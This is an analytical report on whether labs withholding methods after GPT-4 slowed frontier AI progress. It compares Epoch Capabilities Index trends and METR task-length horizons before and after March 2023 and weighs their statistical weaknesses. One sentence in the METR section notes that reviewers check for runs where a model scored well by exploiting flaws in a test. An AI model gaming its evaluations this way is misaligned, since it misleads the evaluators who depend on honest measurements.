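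Take the earlier example of masking, in which secrecy cuts yearly efficiency growth from threefold to twofold while compute grows sixfold. The secrecy cost depends on how fast compute would have grown with open publication:

| Yearly growth in compute with open publication | Combined growth with open publication | Combined growth with secrecy | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold: the investment had other causes | Eighteenfold | Twelvefold | Slower progress |
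| Fourfold: secrecy attracted the extra investment | Twelvefold | Twelvefold | None overall |
| Threefold: secrecy attracted even more of it | Ninefold | Twelvefold | Faster progress |

If secrecy did not attract the investment, it slowed progress by about 14% on a logarithmic scale, since ln 12 / ln 18 is 0.86. The loss of efficiency is the same in all three cases, but where secrecy attracted investment, the additional compute offset some or all of it. An analysis that held compute constant would always find the 14% loss, even if the additional compute had fully offset it.

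One lab's success with investors is also weak evidence about the whole field. Investors may back a secretive lab because it can take customers from its rivals, and money that moves between labs need not increase total compute. That money affects the frontier only if it increases the compute used for the most capable models.

The order of events suggests that ChatGPT's success led to both the secrecy and the investment. ChatGPT came out four months before the GPT-4 report, and executives and researchers told The Logic that the surge in commercial interest had made some companies more secretive. Google's new policy was also a response to ChatGPT. But investors may still have paid more because they expected labs to keep their methods private, and the timing can't show how much more.

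### Why trends may not give an answer

Some of these problems may have no statistical solution. Bostrom comes close to this view when he doubts that theory could settle the effect of openness. Recent work on measuring algorithmic efficiency gives further reasons for it.

Williams could compare genes that became free to use in 2002 with similar genes that became free in 2003. AI has no similar comparison group because there is only one history to observe, and secrecy affected every developer in it. Companies that published their methods, such as DeepSeek, lost access to the closed labs' research, while the closed labs could still read what those companies published. If the closed labs then pulled ahead, comparing the two groups would make secrecy look helpful even if both had slowed down.

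It is hard to measure the effect of secrecy by comparing labs that adopted it at different times, as economists sometimes do with other company policies, because withholding a method mainly harms a lab's rivals. Any slowdown caused by OpenAI's secrecy would appear at Google or Anthropic, so OpenAI's own progress after March 2023 is weak evidence about it. Labs also cut disclosure in stages, so there is no sharp date at which to look for a change in the trend.

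Efficiency figures can also mislead because researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as the improvement that training compute does not explain. If capability is C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is efficiency, then A is C / T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists estimate productivity, and argues that it gives wrong results when new methods work best at large scale. Its extreme case amounts to C = T × min(A, T), in which methods help only to the extent that there is enough compute to use them.

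Suppose A stays at 50. When T is 10, C is 100 and measured efficiency is 10. If a lab raises T to 100 without any new ideas, C rises to 5,000 and measured efficiency rises to 50, an apparent fivefold gain that comes entirely from compute. Growth in compute could therefore hide a loss of ideas even in the efficiency figures, so they are a less direct test of secrecy than they first seem.

Gundlach and colleagues think compute growth may explain much of the measured progress. The gains they studied grew with scale, so the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which older model they use as the reference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated efficiency gains from test results, lacked data on starting models across a wide enough range of compute to check for this dependence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that compute growth may also have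 led labs to develop methods suited to huge training runs. A more open field with less money might have found different methods.

Trends can still rule out some large effects. If capability kept improving at its old rate, other sources of progress, such as compute, must have made up for any drop in the contribution from new ideas. Labs would struggle to hide the compute needed to offset a very large drop, because they have to buy chips and electricity. If the frontier kept its pace with only a little extra compute, the supply of useful ideas is therefore unlikely to have collapsed.

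This reply depends on counting every input, including labs' use of their own models to speed up research. Epoch AI described that effect in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. The reply also limits only how far progress from ideas could have fallen below its earlier rate. Open publication might still have made that progress faster, by an amount the reply does not limit.

### What would decide between the views

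| Question | If secrecy slowed the frontier | If secrecy cost little | If trends cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the capability curves do? | They flattened, or other inputs hid the loss | They kept their pace or steepened | Either result has several possible causes |
| How much did inputs grow? | Enough to hide any loss that the curves do not show | Enough to explain most of the progress | The answer limits a hidden loss but cannot measure it |
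| Did efficiency gains slow? | Yes, especially at the frontier | No | Estimates mix new ideas with the effects of scale |
| Did secrets hold? | Many valuable ones held for a year or more | Most reached rivals within months | Cases show delays, but not ideas that nobody found |

The question about secrets depends least on long-term trends, because researchers can often date when a method first appeared at one lab and when a rival first got it working without knowing either company's compute. Those delays matter most for methods that contributed most to progress, since a minor trick could stay secret for years without slowing the frontier much.

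## What combined benchmark scores show before and after GPT-4

Labs kept publishing test results after they stopped publishing methods, so outsiders can still compare models released before and after the GPT-4 report. But no single test stays informative long enough to compare them all. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, was difficult for GPT-3, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 93% on it in 2025. When Epoch AI tried to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it found that most tests on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were close to their ceiling before GPT-5 appeared. On newer tests, GPT-3 would have scored near zero.

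The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many tests, old and new, into one score for each model. It is the longest general record of the frontier based on benchmarks, and whether it shows a slowdown depends on the date at which one divides it.

### How the index works

Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different papers. They use item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, applies the idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts the score of a model m on a benchmark b from the formula

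score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27% and one with an ability of 150 should score 73%, so the test separates them easily. Models with abilities of 180 and 190 should score 98.2% and 99.3%. The gap in ability is half as large, but the gap in scores falls from 46 percentage points to 1.1.

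A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no tests in common can still be compared through other models that took some of the tests given to each. The original paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no release dates or training compute figures, so nothing in the method forces newer or larger models to score higher.

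The formula doesn't fix the units. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scores of two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has retested it.

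Early scores are much less certain than recent ones. Epoch normally excludes models from before 2023 because few of them have the minimum of four benchmark results it wants for each model. Many of the older results come from developers' own reports, and developers can choose which scores to include. In December 2025, Epoch extended a version of its index back to earlier models. In that version, Google's GLaM, released in December 2021, has an uncertainty interval of 89 to 116. The interval is 115 to 133 for GPT-4 and only 152 to 158 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. At the extreme, a small Meta model from 2022 has an interval of 10 to 119.

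The extended index also doesn't reach back to GPT-3. Epoch AI found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021. The closest model to GPT-3 in the data is InstructGPT, a version of it that OpenAI trained further on human ratings and released in January 2022. The ECI can therefore compare the closed period with only the last fifteen months of the more open one, and it can't show how fast the frontier moved between GPT-3 and the end of 2021.

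### Epoch's trend fits

The December 2025 analysis covers 149 models released over four years, but the fit uses only the 17 that set a new record when they came out. Epoch described their scores with a line that may bend once:

ECI = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for τ and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

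To test how much the result depended on a few models, Epoch repeatedly drew random sets of models from the original data and refitted the line each time. This gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the breakpoint from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The earliest of those dates is three days after the release of GPT-4, so the speedup could have begun almost exactly when OpenAI stopped publishing model details.

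The evidence for any bend is moderate. One standard measure favoured a bent line over a straight one by a factor of 5.7, after penalising the bent line for its extra complexity. In 2,000 random redraws, the bent line scored better about 80% of the time on that measure and 90% on a more lenient one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already found a similar acceleration, also in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 on its own scale. Most of the data are the same, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The paper also tested its method for detecting accelerations on artificial data in which progress never sped up. The method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. It required growth to double, and Epoch's later test used a different rule, so the false alarm rate doesn't carry over directly,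 but it does show how easily a short, noisy series can appear to accelerate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. It tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. A curve that only fits the old data does badly on this test.

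Epoch analyzed four measures and found that progress sped up on three: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index built from several mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted these three measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate.

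The fourth measure, WeirdML, asks models to write machine learning code for unusual problems. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not concentrated on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The result still matters because the three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and labs can train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

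In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the comparison to include models released through August. Reasoning models had advanced the frontier by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch's fitted line for reasoning models also starts about 4.7 points above its line for other models, a gain that would take about nine months at the slower rate.

The slower line begins with GPT-4, so the rates of 6 and 14 both describe models released after OpenAI had stopped publishing details, and they can't be read as the rates before and after secrecy. The April report has nearly the same limit, because GPT-3.5 was the only pre-2023 model it added to the ECI. These studies show that the frontier sped up within the closed period, but they provide very little evidence about how that period compares with the open one.

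The December 2025 analysis does include earlier models. Six record-setting models came out before its April 2024 breakpoint. Four came out between December 2021 and March 2022, and the other two are GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024. The baseline of 8.3 points a year therefore averages fast gains up to GPT-4 with a long pause after it.

### Dividing the record at GPT-4

The rates below come from splitting the December 2025 scores into the periods before and after GPT-4's release. Epoch published the scores, but the rates were calculated separately for this comparison.

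GLaM scored 109.0 in December 2021 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, a rise of about 13 points a year. Claude 3 Opus, the next model to set a record, scored 126.6 almost a year later, a gain of 0.8 points that is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 in November 2025, record scores rose by an average of about 10.5 points a year. When the period is split at GPT-4, progress almost stopped for a year after labs began to withhold details, then recovered, but the average rate after GPT-4 was still about a fifth lower than before.

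The flat year after GPT-4's release is the clearest sign of a slowdown in the index. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed on top for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But OpenAI's rivals kept improving below the frontier during that year, at the earlier rapid rate. When GPT-4 came out, the best model from any other lab in the data was Google's PaLM, at 114.6, and Claude 3 Opus later scored 12 points higher. Why the rivals needed a year to catch up is a question about how fast methods spread between labs.

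The rest of the apparent slowdown depends on choices that are hard to defend as the only reasonable ones:

| How the December 2025 scores are divided | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| At GPT-4, starting from GLaM | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| At GPT-4, using lines fitted to every record-setting model | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| At GPT-4, starting from GPT-3.5 | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| At GPT-4's release date, but leaving GPT-4 out | 7.7 | 13.2 |
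| At Claude 3 Opus, starting from GLaM | 7.9 | 16.0 |

The top two rows show a slowdown and the other three show a speedup. Starting from GPT-3.5 makes such a difference because it came out only three months after GLaM and scored almost 10 points higher. More than half of the rise from GLaM to GPT-4 came in those three months. It would be odd to treat that jump as the normal pace of open science, especially since GLaM's interval extends from about 20 points below its score to about 7 above it.

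GPT-4 has an even larger influence, because it ends one period and begins the next. A high score for GPT-4 makes earlier progress look faster and later progress look slower. Excluding GPT-4 leaves GPT-3.5 as the best model in March 2023 and turns the slowdown into a large speedup, even with the same dividing date. GPT-4 was a real model, so it can't simply be discarded, but a single unusually strong release is weak evidence about the underlying rate of progress.

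A modest error in GPT-4's score would also change the answer. If its true score were 123.3 rather than 125.8, the rates before and after it would be equal, and 123.3 is well inside its interval of 115 to 133. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, which may reflect a real difference between the versions or just noise from having few test results.

The interval for GLaM matters even more. At the extremes of the published intervals, the rise from GLaM to GPT-4 could have been anywhere from slightly below zero to 35 points a year, and the rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro between 7 and 16. These ranges overstate the uncertainty, because errors that large are unlikely to occur at both ends at once, but even much narrower ranges would overlap. The scores therefore cannot establish that the frontier moved more slowly after March 2023. They also cannot rule out that its pace fell by a fifth,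 which is about what secrecy might cause if it had a moderate effect.

### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

People in the industry and the press did report a slowdown, twice. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported within days that Google and Anthropic were also struggling to get the gains they had hoped for. The reports mainly blamed a shortage of new high-quality text written by people, along with the rising cost of training. Ilya Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI, told Reuters that the benefits of making pre-training larger had levelled off. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

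The ECI partly supports the reports. In the September 2026 scores, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by about 8 points in the nineteen months from GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 5 points a year. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6. But o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored 142.7. The reporters had correctly described progress without reasoning training, just as labs were starting to rely on reasoning training to improve their models. Within six months of the reports, o3 had reached 147.1.

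Complaints returned when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. He argued that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains and that labs were settling for refinements to models they had already trained. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He blamed the models' inability to handle situations unlike those in their training data, a problem he thought more scale would not fix.

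GPT-5 scored 150, only 2.5 points more than OpenAI's o3-pro from two months before, but nearly 24 points more than GPT-4. Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 seems to have come from the frequency of releases. Users had already seen most of its progress in o1 and o3, whereas GPT-4 arrived as one large step. Epoch found large gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though it deliberately chose well-known tests on which the older model in each pair had struggled.

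The top score kept rising in the following months. Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the top score rose by about 15 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch's trend line for reasoning models as a whole.

In both rounds of complaints, people blamed limits in the technology rather than labs publishing less. This is only weak evidence that secrecy didn't slow progress much, because people inside a lab would notice a shortage of data long before they noticed that a rival had left a paper unpublished.

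### The newest scores

Progress paused briefly again in the summer of 2026. In Epoch's September data, no model released between Claude Fable 5 and mid-August scored higher than Fable 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest, at 161.6. Epoch's trend line had reached 164.5 by then.

The record then jumped to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who noted that the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra series would have predicted a lower score. Extending the September trend line to early November gives about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for a record-setting model, so the new score is at the top of the range. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

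With this score added, the average pace since March 2023 no longer looks slower than in the open period, even including the flat year. Scores rose about 48 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2, over a little more than three and a half years, or 13 points a year. That matches the rate from GLaM to GPT-4, which came from the way of dividing the data that most favoured finding a slowdown.

This last comparison is rough because Epoch changed its method a week before reporting the record, and scores from the old and new versions may differ by more than an ordinary update would cause. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each ability and narrows it as test results come in. A fair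 comparison would require recalculating the scores for GLaM, GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 together under the new method.

The newest models' scores may also be inflated, because developers can train specifically for well-known tests. Epoch thinks this leads the index to overestimate some models. If the practice has become more common since 2023, part of the measured speedup isn't real. Epoch guards against it by running its own tests and using results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The trial doesn't show whether progress on such work sped up or slowed, because nobody gave GPT-4 the same tasks in 2023.

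### A scale without a natural unit

A more basic objection to every rate in this comparison is that ability on benchmarks, unlike length, has no natural zero. Its ratios also depend on how it is measured. Saying that progress nearly doubled, from 8 to 15 points a year, assumes that a point near the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the top.

The speedup does not depend on the values Epoch chose for its two reference models. Setting them at 0 and 1 instead of 130 and 150 would have shrunk both slopes by the same factor. But stretching one part of the scale more than another can change the result. For example, replacing each score C with ln(C − 100) preserves the ranking of the leading models but turns the doubling of the pace into a slowdown of about 16%. On that scale, scores rise by 0.49 units a year from GLaM to Claude 3 Opus and by 0.41 from Claude 3 Opus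 to Gemini 3 Pro.

Nobody has proposed that scale. One reason to prefer Epoch's is that, under its logistic formula, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. The odds here are the share of the score gained divided by the share missed, and with a slope of 0.1, every ten points multiplies them by 2.7. The formula also accounts for the fact that going from 90% to 95% is usually harder than going from 50% to 55%, which raw percentages treat as equal gains. On Epoch's scale, the first gain is 3.7 times as large as the second.

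The preference is only as reliable as the formula, though, which also assumes that one number can describe what a model can do. That assumption is roughly right, since the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than it predicted on a leading programming test and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If labs have put more effort since 2023 into the skills that benchmarks reward, a single score will rise faster than general ability.

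Epoch says that absolute ECI values are meaningless and that only comparisons between models or slopes are informative. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, which is easier to interpret because task length has a familiar unit.

No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, and no model since has held the lead that long. Stretching the score scale would not change either fact. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between Claude 3 Opus and the summer of 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Shorter leads don't prove that progress sped up, because leads also shorten when more labs compete at the top and each releases models more often.

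## What task-length measurements show from GPT-3 onward

The ECI begins too late to include GPT-3. The non-profit evaluator METR has measurements going back to GPT-2 in 2019, which rate models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. By that measure, frontier progress was slightly faster on average after GPT-4 than before it, despite a standstill of about a year. The difference is too small to be certain.

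### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the answer. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, breaks the original 170 tasks down into 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 longer tasks from a collection called HCAST, and seven research problems that take at least eight hours.

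METR first measures how long its tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

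METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, equivalent to

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%. With an h of one hour and a β of 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

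The last step is to fit a trend across models. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes it as an ordinary regression on release date, which amounts to

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

A rise of 1 in log₂ h is a doubling of the horizon, so the doubling time is 1/b.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. A model with that horizon may still be reliable on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

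### The published doubling times

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the test suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the 33 models. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
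|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The change of tasks accounts for much of the difference between the two columns of doubling times. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. But the speedup was already visible on the original tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

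By early 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in the suite, and their horizons became hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR soon warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Its update of 20 November 2026 therefore added longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months (about 110 days) on the old and new tasks, and reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time is longer than the 89 days in the January figures for the period since 2024. But the two estimates use different tasks and models, so the gap is poor evidence of a recent slowdown.

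None of these figures compares the period before GPT-4 with the period after it. The trends since 2023 and 2024 leave out the years when labs still published model details, and the trend since 2019 combines those years with later ones. The 196-day figure in the newer column also relies on old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not run those models on the new suite, partly because it would have had to rework the software that connects them to tools.

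### Before and after GPT-4

Only the original suite includes both GPT-3 and models from late 2025, so it gives the fairest comparison. METR published the horizons below. The last column, calculated for this report, extends the average pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4 beyond March 2023. The doubling times that follow were also calculated for this report, using METR's horizons and the models' release dates.

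| Model | Release | Time horizon | Horizon at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | – |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 65 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 79 minutes |
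| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 118 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 171 minutes |

GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, which is 5.2 doublings in 33.5 months, or one every 6.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes was 54 times as long as GPT-4's, which is 5.7 doublings in just over 32 months, or one every 5.6 months. At the earlier pace, the frontier would have reached 289 minutes about five months later than it did.

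The later average includes a long standstill. GPT-4o, released fourteen months after GPT-4, had less than half the horizon expected from the earlier pace. Horizons grew even less on the enlarged suite, from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version and about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. METR also reports the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which fell slightly across the same three models, from 37 seconds to 34 and then 29.

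Frontier models then caught up with the earlier trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly below it in February 2025, and o3 was above it two months later. If secrecy caused the standstill, it lowered task lengths only temporarily, since they grew faster afterwards than before GPT-4. This recovery happened even though the leading labs had not resumed publishing their methods.

Progress was also uneven while labs were publishing. The horizon doubled only twice in the almost 22 months from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, then more than three times in the year before GPT-4. If the earlier period started at GPT-3.5, the horizon would have doubled every 3.8 months before GPT-4, and the later rate of one doubling every 5.6 months would look like a clear slowdown. Starting at GPT-3.5 had the opposite effect on the ECI. Starting at GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, gives one doubling every 6.7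 months for the earlier period, close to the rate from GPT-3.

METR's trend includes only these three models from before 2023, and their horizons are based mostly on the 66 very short tasks. To test whether those tasks distorted the trend, METR left them out and projected the 2023 to 2025 trend backwards. The result agreed with the trend since 2019. This makes a gross error in the early horizons less likely, but there are still only three models from that period.

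GPT-4's horizon is also uncertain, with an interval of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. If the true figure was about 7 minutes, the rates of progress before and after GPT-4 were equal. If it was 2.5 minutes, the doubling time fell from 8.3 months to 4.7, and if it was 10.3 minutes, the doubling time rose from 5.5 months to 6.7. Claude Opus 4.5's interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the doubling time after GPT-4 could be anywhere from 7.4 months (at 110 minutes) to 4.1 months (at 1,268 minutes).

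The curve-fitting error that METR (2026) corrected in March 2026 matters less. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by as much as 20%, but taking the full 20% off Claude Opus 4.5 would lengthen the later doubling time only to 6.0 months, still shorter than 6.5. For these measurements to have missed a large and lasting slowdown after GPT-4, several errors would therefore have to bias them in the same direction.

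### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

Like a point on the ECI, a doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, difficulty for the models hardly rose. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

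GPT-4 and the models of the following year were near the lower end of that easy range, and a small improvement should have moved them far up it. They stayed where they were, which suggests that the frontier barely improved on this kind of work. Because small improvements produce large gains in this range, part of the very fast growth in 2024 probably came from the shape of the scale.

The growth above 30 minutes cannot have the same explanation. On the enlarged suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. Both horizons are well beyond the flat part of Fithian's curve.

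The data are not enough to determine whether this is a permanent change of pace. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped trends to the January 2026 results and finds that they match about equally well, although their forecasts differ widely. This is a minor problem for comparing progress before and after 2023, because the dispute is mostly over how to extrapolate.

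### Errors in the human times

Witkin argues that METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans are too unreliable to support any conclusion. The original study had 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited many of the people through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for success and another for the fastest person on each task, so most had a financial reason to work slowly. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired professionals.

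The data are weakest for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the other 26 take.

If every human time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling times would not change. Halving all the horizons, for example, lowers log₂ h by 1 for every model without changing the slope. Witkin replies that the errors need not be uniform. Specialists may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case METR has exaggerated the long horizons most.

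The comparison of growth rates before and after GPT-4 is sensitive to errors in METR's estimates of human completion times. If METR overestimated these times by a factor 1.7 times larger for tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's level than for tasks near GPT-4's, the two rates would be the same. If it overestimated the long times fivefold and the short ones not at all, the doubling time after GPT-4 would be 9.4 months, a marked slowdown.

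But Witkin's essay also gives evidence that METR overestimated the shorter times. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, which are close to GPT-4's level, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit answers. If METR overestimated these tasks by the same factor as the long ones, the doubling time after GPT-4 would stay at 5.6 months. Growth before GPT-4 would look slower, because the few-second tasks that set GPT-3's horizon leave little room for the same error.

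METR's published intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, as Witkin points out. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyzed the data to include that uncertainty, accounting for tasks with only a few human attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

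Noisy human times therefore don't make the trend meaningless. But the small gain after GPT-4 is still uncertain, because 6.5 and 5.6 months differ by only 14%, and errors of 10% in opposite directions would erase that difference.

METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for other tasks, and recent progress was faster than METR's figures suggest. This bias would work in the opposite direction to the one Witkin describes. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on who attempted which tasks, which is needed to settle the question.

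### Tasks that suit reinforcement learning

Like the problems labs use to train reasoning models, METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. Models may also have seen some of the tasks or their solutions during training. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* adds that only six tasks took two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A lab could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, whether or not the model got better at anything else. Such problems would inflate the horizons of recent models more than that of GPT-3, which came out before labs trained models to do long tasks.

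METR's original study rated its tasks for "messiness", or features of ordinary work such as changing conditions and mistakes that are hard to undo. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the horizons differed widely. In a comment at Transformer, which published the essay, Witkin objected that many of the human completion times in the cross-domain study were guesses and that labs also train heavily for those tests. The agreement between domains is therefore weaker support than it would be if the tests' flaws were independent.

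The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it had rated models a year earlier "clearly below" it.

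Two grades a year apart aren't enough to tell whether the pace changed in 2023. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Progress in judgment could have slowed after GPT-4 without affecting the time horizons.

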